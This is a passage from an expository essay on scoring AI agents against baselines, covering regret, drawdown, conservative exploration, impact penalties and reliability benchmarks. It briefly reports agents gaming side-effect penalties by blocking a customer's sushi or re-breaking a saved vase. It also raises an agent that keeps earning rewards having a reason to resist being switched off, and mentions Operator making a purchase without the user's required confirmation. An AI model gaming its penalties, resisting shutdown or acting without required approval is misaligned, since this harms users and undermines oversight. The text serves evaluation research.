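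*Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that an option on the menu can affect the choice only if it is strictly the best one in some state, so adding an obviously inferior decoy does nothing. The new option in the example matters because it is the best one in state 1.

But a person who controls the menu still has a lot of power over the choice. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one state can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds the right new option. The new option should do so well in that state that regret there outweighs regret everywhere else, but badly enough in another state that it isn't chosen itself.

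Theorists have tried to repair the minimax regret rule. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight properties that a rational rule should have and shows that an iterated version has all of them, but only for certain decision problems. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) develops a version for people whose plans should still make sense to them after new data arrive.

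Manski's defence is reasonable for a single decision, where the available options are part of the problem, but it is less persuasive for ranking AI agents. Suppose the two states are two tasks, the options are agents, and the baseline on each task is the best agent in the field. Bold ranks above safe, but adding a third agent that scores 11 and 0 on the two tasks puts safe above bold, although neither has changed. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the baseline before the comparison. The ranking then depends on the choice of baseline, but a new agent can't reverse it.

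### A sale that happens once

Some single decisions involve waiting. Suppose a seller sees one price at a time, must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, and has to take the last price if they refuse all the others. They know only that every price will be between 25 and 100. An influential 2001 analysis of this problem by Ran El-Yaniv and colleagues compares the price the seller gets with the best price of the whole period.

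A good rule is to accept the first price of at least 50. If such a price appears, the seller gets at least 50 and the best price can't be above 100. If none appears, the seller gets at least 25 and the best price was below 50. Either way, they get at least half of the best price.

If prices can range from 25 to 100, no rule without randomness can guarantee the seller more than half of the best price. Suppose the first price is 50. If the seller accepts it, the next price may be 100, and if they refuse it, all the rest may be 25. They get half of the best price in both cases. *Advice Complexity of the Online Search Problem* (2016) gives the general result. With prices between $m$ and $M$, the best threshold is $\sqrt{Mm}$, and the best price is then at most $\sqrt{M/m}$ times what the seller gets.

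The guarantee limits the percentage by which the sale falls short of the best price, including prices after the sale, whereas percentage drawdown includes only the prices up to the sale. If prices go 40, 50, 100, the seller accepts 50, the highest price so far. The drawdown at the sale is zero, although the seller misses half of the best price. If prices go 49, 30, 25, the seller has to accept 25. The drawdown is then 49%, the same as the shortfall, because no later price could be higher. Under this rule, drawdown at the sale is zero whenever a price reaches the threshold, however much the seller misses afterwards, and equals the shortfall whenever no price does.

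The choice between percentages and units also changes the best threshold. A seller who wants to minimise the largest possible shortfall in units should accept the first price of at least 62.5, halfway between the two limits:

| Threshold | Guaranteed share of the best price | Largest possible shortfall in units |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 50 |
| 62.5 | 40% | 37.5 |

Both rules depend on knowing the range of prices in advance. If a price of 400 is possible after all, a seller who accepts 50 may get only an eighth of the best price. The cushion rule has the same weakness when a loss exceeds the assumed worst case. An agent deciding when to stop searching for a better solution often has no reliable upper limit on how good the next one might be.

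## When the baseline cannot be held or run

An index fund is an unusually convenient baseline. It has a published price at every moment, an investor could have held it from the start and can switch to it at any time, and the price hardly moves when one small investor buys. The drawdown of a lead relies on all of these properties, and most agent tasks lack at least one of them:

| | Writing software | Negotiating a price | Running a shop |
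|---|---|---|---|
| Value at every step | Test results, which may stay low until the last part is in place | Usually none until the two sides agree | A bank balance, which leaves out unsold stock |
| What the baseline would have earned from the start | Unknown until someone runs it | Unknown, and a real buyer can't repeat the conversation | Unknown outside a simulator |
| What the baseline inherits if it takes over midway | The agent's code | The agent's concessions | The agent's stock, debts and reputation |
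| Effect of the agent on the baseline's later payoffs | Large | Large | Large for its own stock, small for overall demand |

An agent could nearly always have followed a different policy from the start, even if nobody knows what that policy would have earned. Switching to it midway is harder. TERMS-Bench, a bargaining benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, allows offers to move only towards the other side, so a tougher negotiator who takes over in the fifth round can't withdraw what the agent conceded in the first four. By contrast, an investor who switches to an index gets the same percentage return from then on as someone who has held it for years.

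### A harvest the agent did not prepare

Suppose a task has four steps. The baseline spends three steps building a tool, which earns nothing, and then uses it to earn 12 points. The agent works without the tool and earns 2 points at every step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Agent's points | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Agent's lead | 2 | 4 | 6 | −4 | |

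The maximum drawdown of the lead is 10, all of it from step 4. If the baseline were an index, the agent could have earned 10 more points by switching to it just before step 4. But the agent has no tool at that point, so a baseline that took over would start building one and earn nothing. The real missed opportunity is 4 points, and the agent could have taken it only at step 1.

A market price prevents this mistake. If investors could buy shares in the baseline, the share price would rise as the tool neared completion, and anyone who bought just before step 4 would pay for the work already done.

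Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define a kind of regret that takes account of such effects. Let $r_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the payoff at step $t$, which may depend on every action so far. If the agent plays $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and the baseline would play $y_1,\dots,y_T$, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{standard regret} &= \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, r_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y_t) - r_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) \,\big], \\
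\text{policy regret} &= \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, r_t(y_1,\dots,y_t) - r_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) \,\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

(They use losses instead of payoffs and average over the agent's random choices.) Standard regret scores each of the baseline's actions in the agent's history. In the example, nobody has built the tool in that history, so the baseline gets 0 for using it and the agent's standard regret is −8. Policy regret scores the baseline's actions in the history they would have produced, which gives the correct figure of 4.

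Arora and colleagues point out that standard regret describes an impossible situation, in which the environment reacts to one set of actions while the player takes another. A learner can also exploit it. If some action makes every option bad in the next round, a learner that keeps taking it has low regret because the alternatives it is compared with do as badly as it does. A coding agent that has broken a program beyond repair incurs no standard regret afterwards, since nothing it could do would help.

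Policy regret is much harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Suppose a learner's first action is $y$ with probability $p$. An environment could subtract 1 point in every later round if the first action was $y$, and nothing otherwise. Over $T$ rounds the learner loses about $pT$ points on average, but it would have lost none by repeating any other action. Before its first action, the learner has no information about which action will be penalized.

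The guarantee is possible if the environment's memory is short, meaning that payoffs depend only on the current action and the previous $m$. The learner can then achieve it by repeating each choice for a block of more than $m$ rounds. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, its payoffs are what they would have been if it had always made that choice. With a fixed list of options, policy regret then grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, compared with roughly $T^{1/2}$ for standard regret. For a million rounds that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. Short memory is a reasonable assumption for separate deals with different buyers, but not for a program whose design the agent chose at step 1.

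When actions have lasting effects, the previous section's formula for the largest interval regret needs to change. Let $W_{s,t}$ be what the baseline would earn between steps $s$ and $t$ if it took over the situation the agent had created by step $s$, and let $V_t$ be the agent's running total. The worst missed opportunity against that baseline is

$$\max_{0 \le s \le t \le T} \big[\, W_{s,t} - (V_t - V_s) \,\big].$$

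In the example, this gives 4. When the agent doesn't affect the baseline's payoffs, $W_{s,t}$ is the baseline's gain between the two steps in its own run, and the formula is again the drawdown of the lead. Otherwise, every starting step $s$ needs a separate run or estimate of the baseline.

### When someone can run the default

Companies often have a familiar default that they can return to at any time. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a firm that wants to try new versions of its website, but whose earnings must never fall more than 10% below what the current version would have earned. They treat this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's payoff.

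Let $\mu_0$ be the default's average payoff, $\mu_{I_s}$ the average payoff of the option picked in round $s$, and $\alpha$ the share that the firm is willing to lose. The budget after $t$ rounds is

$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t ,$$

and it must never be negative. In each round, a standard learning algorithm proposes the option that might plausibly be best. The learner then makes a pessimistic estimate of what the budget would be after trying it. If the estimate is negative, the learner uses the default instead.

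Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Every round of the default adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested option might earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.45, so the learner has to use the default nine times before its first experiment. Experiments become more frequent once it knows which options are safe.

With high probability, this rule keeps the budget from going negative in any round. It adds a term of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ times a logarithm to the learner's regret, where $K$ is the number of alternatives to the default. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid about this much added regret. A simpler plan is to use the default until the budget can cover all future experiments, but this multiplies the guaranteed regret by a factor of order $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in the example.

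The budget works like the cushion of an investor with a drawdown limit, and the default takes the place of cash. The default is better than cash in that a learner can use it to refill an empty budget, whereas an investor who reaches the limit can't return to risky assets.

But the rule limits regret since the start, so it doesn't limit the drawdown of the lead. A learner that is 100 points ahead of the default may lose all 100 and still satisfy the constraint. To prevent this, the required total would have to rise with the learner's lead, as Grossman and Zhou's floor rises with the peak. The guarantee also applies to average payoffs, so bad luck can make actual revenue fall further.

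*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) includes a version that enforces the constraint only at set checkpoints, which lets the budget go negative between them. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the constraint to a default that chooses a different action each time, as a company's existing strategy usually does.

#### When the default inherits a mess

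In a bandit problem, the default is as good after a failed experiment as before it. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to tasks where actions change the situation. In those tasks, switching back to the default may not rebuild the budget, because the agent may be in a situation the default would never have reached.

They compare the expected reward of the policies the agent has used with the default's expected reward from the same starting point. Using actual rewards would be too strict, because even the best policy can fall behind through bad luck. An allowance for luck would have to grow with the square root of the number of steps.

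The paper's main algorithm assumes that the agent will eventually get from any situation to any other, whatever policy it follows. This rules out permanent damage, so the guarantee wouldn't cover an agent that can delete a database with no backup. The paper also covers tasks divided into fixed-length episodes that all start from the same situation, which a developer can arrange by resetting a test environment. Each episode then counts as one round of a bandit problem, and the constraint applies only to the total over whole episodes. It doesn't limit how far the agent falls behind within one.

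### When someone can only simulate it

A simulator lets an evaluator calculate the best possible policy, or oracle, and measure regret against it. The oracle for TERMS-Bench is optimal only for that simulator's buyers and sellers. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent told the other side's secrets can beat it, because the oracle solves a simplified version of the game in which quantities take a limited set of values. To find out why an agent falls short, they can repeat the same negotiation after telling the agent either the other side's actual limit or what an ideal observer would infer about the other side, and see how much its profit improves.

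Most tasks are too complicated to calculate an oracle for, but an evaluator can save the state of the task after some step, let the baseline take over from there, and compare its result with the agent's. This is a direct estimate of $W_{s,t}$. If the simulator uses the same random numbers for both, chance affects them equally, at least until their actions diverge. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes several methods of this kind for language-model agents. CausalFlow, for example, replaces one step of a failed run with a feasible alternative and checks whether the run then succeeds. C3 keeps the history before a decision fixed and samples other messages or actions the agent could have chosen.

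Running the baseline from every saved state takes a lot of computation. On a 100-step task, one run from each state takes 5,050 steps, and 20 runs from each take 101,000, about a thousand times as many as the original run. The repetitions are necessary because the score is a maximum, so noise inflates it, as it inflates the best test result of a policy that never changes. If the baseline is no better than the agent and a single run from each starting point has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, averaging 20 runs at each point reduces the largest gap from about 25 to about 5.6, even though the agent missed no opportunity.

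An evaluator can save money by testing only a few important steps, but has to choose both the steps and the baseline before seeing which steps look bad. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging agents for actions with outside effects, with the charge measured against a default action. A contract fixes the default in advance so that an operator can't pick whichever one makes the charge smallest.

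### When only logs exist

Sometimes an evaluator has nothing but records of what an agent did. Off-policy estimation uses them to estimate what another policy would have earned. Its basic version gives more weight to the runs that the other policy would have been more likely to produce. With $n$ recorded runs, the estimate is

$$\hat{B} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i , \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_b(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})} ,$$

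where $G_i$ is the total score of run $i$, and $\pi_b$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the baseline and the agent would take the recorded action $a_{i,t}$ after the history $h_{i,t}$. Suppose an agent makes one choice, picking option A 80% of the time and option B 20% of the time, and A earns 5 while B earns 10. To evaluate a baseline that always picks B, one gives the B runs a weight of $1/0.2 = 5$ and the A runs a weight of zero. In 100 runs with 20 Bs, the estimate is $20 \times 5 \times 10 / 100 = 10$, which is correct.

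The method fails if the agent never does what the baseline would have done, because the logs then contain no evidence about how the baseline's choice would have turned out. Garcelon and colleagues mention the same difficulty in reverse, where developers trying to judge a new policy from a default policy's logs need the default to have explored widely.

On long tasks, few logged runs match the baseline, even when the agent tries every option. If the agent picks one of two options at random at each step and the baseline always picks a particular one, on average only 1 run in 1,024 matches the baseline for 10 steps. For 50 steps, it is about 1 in $10^{15}$. An evaluator could instead build a model of the task from the logs and run the baseline in it, but small errors in the model add up over many steps.

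Even exact average success rates for the agent and the baseline don't show how often the agent missed a success that the baseline would have had. Suppose each succeeds on half of all tasks. If they succeed on the same half, the agent never missed such a success, but if they succeed on opposite halves, it missed one on 50% of tasks. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) makes the same point about medical treatments, where even a perfect randomised experiment only sets limits on how many people would have done better under another treatment.

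The same paper warns that ranking options by how often they do worse than another can produce a cycle. Suppose three agents score 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 on three tasks. The first does worse than the second on two of the three tasks, as does the second against the third and the third against the first, although all three average 2. Average regret avoids this problem and is easier to estimate, but it is not a worst-case score.

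### Three ways to define doing nothing

Researchers who try to stop agents from causing side effects have argued for years about which baseline to use. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward, based on how far the world has moved from some baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three choices, each of which resembles one way of measuring a missed opportunity:

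| Baseline | What the world is compared with | Unwanted behaviour it can reward | Similar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the agent began | Preventing changes that other people want | Drawdown, which also uses a past value |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing since the start | Undoing its own good work | Regret against the baseline's own run |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing at the last step | Leaving its own mess in place | Standard regret |

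One test of the starting-state baseline used a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. Under two of the three measures of change tried, the agent took the dish off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it. Drawdown could have a similar effect on a coding agent. If an update to an outside library makes some tests fail, the agent's score falls from its peak, so the agent has a reason to block the update even if the program needs it.

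The inaction baseline avoids this because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in another test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. With this baseline, five of the eight versions of the penalty led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, so that it broke as it would have without the agent.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare acting with not acting at each step. Their agent passed all five of their tests with this stepwise baseline. It failed the vase test with the inaction baseline and two other tests with the starting state as the baseline. The tests were small grid worlds, and the agents in this comparison had a perfect model, which most evaluators lack, for predicting what would happen if they did nothing.

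Comparing acting with not acting also has a drawback. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of a car that has already accelerated towards a red light with a pedestrian crossing. Doing nothing now means hitting the pedestrian, so the agent receives no further penalty for carrying on and may receive one for stopping. It received the penalty for the predicted accident when it accelerated, and braking does not reverse it. Comparing with the best available action would avoid this problem, because the agent could still brake, but the evaluator would have to know which action was best.

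Vika suggests going back to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so it gains nothing by breaking the vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that discourages agents from undoing their good work but lets them clean up after themselves.

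### What could take the place of cash

The cushion rule needs a safe fallback, and doing nothing is often unsafe for an agent. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it stops acting. A baseline that crashes is also a very low standard. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent driving on a winding road would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would have caused a crash that spilled it too. Following the road would be a better default, but someone has to design that policy for each task, and for many tasks nobody knows how.

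*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses as its baseline what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. People would then carry on with the work themselves, so this baseline differs from an idle agent. If they would have earned 20, the best possible agent would have earned 100 and the actual agent earned 60, then the agent fell 40 short of the best possible result but earned 40 more than people would have without it. Regret against the best possible result can't distinguish a disappointing agent from a harmful one, so an evaluator should report both comparisons. But this baseline is only available before the agent starts, because halfway through, the people may have moved to other jobs and the agent may have changed the situation they would return to.

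An agent may therefore need several safe outcomes to fall back on. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that a safe outcome is useful only if the agent can reach it. If each outcome on a list has an independent 20% chance of being reachable, the agent will have to go through five on average to find one that works. A coding agent might restore a saved version, hand the work to a person, or switch off the new feature, but none of these will recall an email it has already sent.

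The cushion rule can account for the loss from stopping. The agent may take a step only if, in every situation the step could lead to, the loss from stopping would fit inside the remaining cushion. Suppose an agent has a cushion of 14 and its next step could lose 6. That would leave 8, so the original rule permits the step. But if stopping afterwards would lose another 10, the agent could no longer stop without breaking the limit, so it shouldn't take the step.

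This stricter rule can forbid useful work. If abandoning a database transfer halfway loses 30, an agent with a cushion of 14 can't begin one, however reliably such transfers succeed. The safe policy here should be to finish the transfer. If the worst loss from finishing is only 5, the agent can start the transfer and commit to completing it. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss from the current situation takes the place of cash, and it may change several times during a task.

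### What could take the place of position size

An investor close to the limit can hold less, and some agents can reduce their exposure in a similar way. Wu and colleagues note that internet companies usually test a new website on a small share of their visitors. If 10% of visitors see the new version and it earns nothing, the company loses about 10% of its revenue during the test. An agent can also message one customer before messaging a thousand, or work on a copy of a program and release it to a few users first.

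Other actions, such as signing a contract, have no smaller version. Signing with probability 10% reduces the expected loss by 90%, but if the agent does sign, the loss is as large as ever. A limit on average losses could allow this, but a limit on the worst drawdown could not, so an agent with only such actions available may have to choose between taking the whole risk and doing nothing.

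## When the task is not a series of repeated returns

An agent that once fell 25 points behind its baseline may be worse than the baseline, or it may be just as good and have had a run of bad luck. To tell which, an evaluator needs to know how far an equally good agent could fall behind by luck alone, and that requires a model of how results vary from step to step. The usual model for an investment treats each period's return as a new draw from the same distribution, which doesn't fit many agent tasks.

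### How drawdown grows with the length of the record

Magdon-Ismail, Atiya and colleagues (2004), in *On the maximum drawdown of a Brownian motion*, calculated the expected maximum drawdown of Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Let $\mu$ be the walk's average gain per step, called its drift, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each step. Over a long record of $T$ steps, the expected maximum drawdown is approximately

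$$
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\mu}\left(0.635 + \tfrac12 \ln T + \ln \dfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) & \text{if } \mu > 0,\\[2ex]
1.2533\,\sigma\sqrt{T} & \text{if } \mu = 0,\\[1ex]
|\mu|\,T + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{|\mu|} & \text{if } \mu < 0.
\end{cases}
$$

It grows like the logarithm of time if the drift is positive, like the square root if there is no drift, and in proportion to time if the drift is negative. Magdon-Ismail and colleagues found the constant 0.635 numerically. Bermin and Holm (2025), in *Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Positive Drift*, later proved that it is half the sum of $\ln 2$ and Euler's constant, 0.577. With noise of 1 per step, the formulas give:

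| Average gain per step | 2,500 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 22 | 29 |
| 0 | 63 | 125 |
| −0.1 | 260 | 1,010 |

The middle row describes the lead of an agent that is exactly as good as its baseline. On average the lead goes nowhere, but its maximum drawdown, which is the agent's largest interval regret, keeps growing. The expected figure is about 12.5 after 100 steps and 25 after 400. (These figures assume continuous observation. A record of separate steps misses some of the peaks and troughs, which lowers the average by about 1 point.)

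Suppose an evaluator rejects any agent whose worst shortfall exceeds 20 points. Among agents as good as the baseline, this rule rejects about 7% of those with 100-step records and almost 60% of those with 400-step records. The evaluator therefore can't compare raw worst shortfalls between records of different lengths.

Dividing drawdown by the square root of the number of steps corrects for record length only when the drift is zero. For an agent that gains 0.1 points per step on its baseline, the result falls from 0.45 at 2,500 steps to 0.29 at 10,000, so a longer record makes the same agent look better. *Maximum Drawdown* (Magdon-Ismail and Atiya, 2004) proposes scaling laws for comparing funds with records of different lengths, based on how drawdown depends on average return and volatility. But an evaluator often doesn't know an agent's drift relative to the baseline, and may be running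 the test to measure it. Cutting every record to the same length is cruder but doesn't require knowing the drift.

Even a good investment will have a large drawdown if someone holds it long enough. Bermin and Holm's example is an asset similar to the S&P 500, with an average logarithmic return of 10% a year and a volatility of 20%. It has a one-in-ten chance of a maximum drawdown above 52.3% over 10 years, and above 70.5% over 100 years. Nouri concludes in *Expected Maximum Drawdowns Under Constant and Stochastic Volatility* (2006) that a raw drawdown has little value as a statistic, and even less as a prediction, unless you know the process that generated the returns.

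### Deciding when to stop a manager

Investment firms use this kind of model to decide whether a manager in drawdown has lost their skill. The usual measure of skill is the Sharpe ratio, which in these models is the average yearly return divided by the yearly volatility. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, calculate how long and how deep a drawdown must be to be surprising for a given Sharpe ratio. A manager whose Sharpe ratio stays at 0.5 still has a 5% chance of ending a ten-year record in a drawdown that has lasted seven years or more.

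A surprising drawdown has three possible explanations: the manager was unlucky, the firm overestimated the manager's skill, or the model is wrong about how returns behave. Rej and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish bad luck from overestimated skill, but they consider it a useful warning.

*Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) uses the same model to produce tables for managers. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10%, the median maximum drawdown is 7.7% after one year and 13.7% after five. One such strategy in ten does worse than 13.2% after one year and 21.6% after five. Landolfi treats these one-in-ten figures as the point at which to lower one's estimate of the Sharpe ratio or stop the strategy. But a Sharpe ratio of 1 measured over three years has a standard error of about 0.7, so the true value could easily be 0.3 or 1.7,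 and the manager may be using the wrong row of the table.

Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, ask at what loss a firm should dismiss a manager and how long it should wait for a recovery. Suppose monthly returns are independent and normally distributed, with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. After $t$ months, the manager has a 5% chance of a total return below

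$$\mu t - z\sigma\sqrt{t}, \qquad z = 1.645 .$$

This bound falls at first because the noise grows faster than the average gain. *A set of functions for Triple Penance Rule*, which implements the method in the programming language R, gives the lowest point as a loss of $(z\sigma)^2/4\mu$ after $(z\sigma/2\mu)^2$ months. The bound returns to zero after $(z\sigma/\mu)^2$ months, four times as long, so the recovery takes three times as long as the fall, whatever the manager's skill. For a manager who averages 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 2%, the bound reaches a loss of 5.4% after about 11 months and returns to zero after about 43.

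The 5% chance applies to one date at a time. A firm that dismissed managers with exactly this skill the first time their loss from the starting value reached 5.4% would eventually dismiss about 26% of them through bad luck if it checked continuously, and about 19% if it checked monthly. A firm that set a fixed limit on the fall from the running maximum would eventually dismiss everyone, because the expected maximum drawdown keeps growing even when the drift is positive.

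The rule also depends on returns being independent. Bailey and López de Prado find that ignoring serial correlation can lead to underestimating the possible losses of hedge fund strategies by as much as 70%. They estimate that some funds may be dismissing more than three times as many skilled managers as they consider acceptable. CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts, reports that the two researchers tested the method on monthly hedge fund indices from 1990 to 2013 and found recoveries as short as 1.6 times the length of the fall.

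For funds, the assumption that the future resembles the past is at least partly right. Yan and Riley found that mutual funds' maximum drawdowns persist over time and indicate something about the manager's skill. But waiting for a recovery makes sense only if the average return is positive and stays positive after the fall. That may not be true for an agent that has damaged its own working environment.

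### Where agent tasks don't fit

Suppose an agent attempts ten unrelated tasks, gaining a point for each success and losing one for each failure. If it succeeds on the first five and fails the last five, its total rises to 5 and drops back to 0, for a maximum drawdown of 5. If successes and failures alternate, starting with a success, the maximum drawdown is 1. The agent performs equally well in both cases, and the drawdowns differ only because the tasks are listed in a different order.

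There are 252 ways to arrange five successes and five failures:

| Maximum drawdown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | 6 | 96 | 104 | 40 | 6 |

The average over all orders is about 2.8. An evaluator could report that average to remove the effect of order, but for tasks scored this way it depends only on the success rate and the number of tasks, so it would add no new information.

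Other tasks produce no value path. In GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and work with files, the agent's final answer is either right or wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the score never falls during the task, so failed and successful runs both have zero drawdown. Yet in a failed run, the agent may have gone wrong long before the end. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine language models on artificial tasks with many dependent steps and found that the first error tended to come about a third of the way through. An evaluator can create a path by giving points for partial progress, but then has to decide how many points unfinished work should earn.

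A record may also stop before anyone can see whether a loss is permanent. Suppose two coding agents each have 100 passing tests and drop to 60 just before the time limit. The first has taken a module apart to rebuild it and would have reached 110 with ten more minutes. The second has deleted data with no backup. Both have a maximum drawdown of 40, and would still have it if they continued along the paths 100, 60, 110 and 100, 60, 60. Their average drawdowns would then differ, at 13.3 and 26.7, but only because the first agent had time to recover.

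A count of passing tests doesn't reflect each agent's chance of recovery, as a market price would. An evaluator would have to estimate that chance separately, by letting the run continue or by having someone try to repair what the agent left behind. Even then, recovery can depend on facts outside the task. Rabanser and colleagues mention OpenAI's Operator, an agent that made a purchase without getting the user's confirmation, as it was supposed to. Whether the user can recover the money depends on the shop's refund policy.

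### Worst-case scores for separate rollouts

An evaluator with a set of separate rollouts can measure bad outcomes without ordering the rollouts. CVaR, for example, is the average score of the worst 5% of rollouts, so their order doesn't affect it. It works best when scores cover a range. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, an agent that fails 2% of the time has a CVaR of 0.6, but agents that fail 5% and 50% of the time both have a CVaR of zero. If each rollout has a usable value path, the evaluator can instead average the worst maximum drawdowns, as Goldberg and Mahmoud do with CED.

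The worst result in $k$ runs is easier to explain, but it depends on $k$ much as maximum drawdown depends on the length of a record. An agent with a 1% chance of disaster in each run has about a 5% chance of at least one disaster in 5 runs, and a 63% chance in 100 runs. Evaluators therefore need to give every agent the same number of runs. Even after 130 independent runs without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate is about 2.3%.

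Success on all $k$ runs, often written pass^k, measures whether people can depend on an agent repeatedly. It differs from pass@k, which requires only one success. Suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in 5 runs | 99.97% | 80% |
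| Success in all 5 runs | 33% | 80% |

A user who can check the answers and try again would prefer agent A, but one who needs the agent to work unattended would probably prefer B, because they can learn which tasks not to give it.

None of these pass-or-fail scores distinguishes a harmless failure from a harmful one, but an evaluator can do so by weighting each failure by its severity. On Rabanser and colleagues' scale, four minor violations (0.25 each) count as much as one severe violation (1). These weights may suit customer service, but an evaluator who expects harms of very different sizes needs a wider scale, because four misplaced commas are not as bad as a deleted database.

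Averaging the weights can also improve an agent's score when it does more harm. Rabanser and colleagues' harm score is one minus the average severity of the tasks in which the agent broke a rule. An agent whose only violation is severe scores 0. If it also commits a minor violation in each of three other tasks, its harm score rises to about 0.56. Its separate compliance score would fall, so a reader who looks at both scores will notice. Counting severe violations avoids the problem.

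### What repeated runs have found

Rabanser and colleagues use twelve measures, none of which depends on the order of the tasks. They tested 15 models on the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and on τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated customers who want refunds or changes to bookings. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. They turned off deliberate randomness where they could, so most of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences between runs.

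| Property | How they measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated each task and compared outcomes, actions and costs | Outcomes varied for all models; agents used similar actions each time but in different orders |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats | Most models handled faults and new formats well, but many did worse when instructions were reworded |
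| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were and compared this with the results | Confidence matched average success better in recent models, but on GAIA it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones |
| Safety | Had a language model look for violations and grade them | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. This variation is harmless if every method works, which is one reason to look at consistent outcomes separately from consistent actions.

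Their measure of consistent outcomes is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2\hat p_i - 1)^2 ,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on task $i$, and $n$ is the number of tasks. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so the measure is useful only next to a success rate. Five runs per task also inflate it. An agent whose results are coin tosses should score 0, but with five runs its expected score is 0.2, because the share of successes in so few runs varies by chance around one half. The true consistency of the less consistent models is therefore even lower than the published scores suggest.

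The study covers two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and its safety results depend on a language model's judgement. Its newest models date from mid-2026, so current agents may score differently. The method will still be usable on new models, and it requires no value path, baseline or market.

### When a long task does form a series

Drawdown is easier to interpret when the task fixes the order of the steps and a typical late step resembles a typical early one. The linked deals in TERMS-Bench come fairly close to this. The agent pays the same fees throughout, meets a new buyer or seller each time, and adds every gain or loss to the same balance. A year of running a shop is less regular because a successful shop grows and demand changes with the seasons.

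The steps within a single problem often depend on each other too much to be treated as repeated returns. In Mittal's longer tasks, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error. Results were worst on a task that required following a hidden chain of links. GPT-4o-mini always succeeded with two or four links, but its success rate fell to 20% with eight and 7% with sixteen. These rates are out of date, since most of the models date from 2024 and current agents can complete much longer tasks. But whenever one mistake spoils everything after it, the later steps are not new draws from the same distribution. The number of steps before the first unrecovered error would describe such an agent better than its drawdown.

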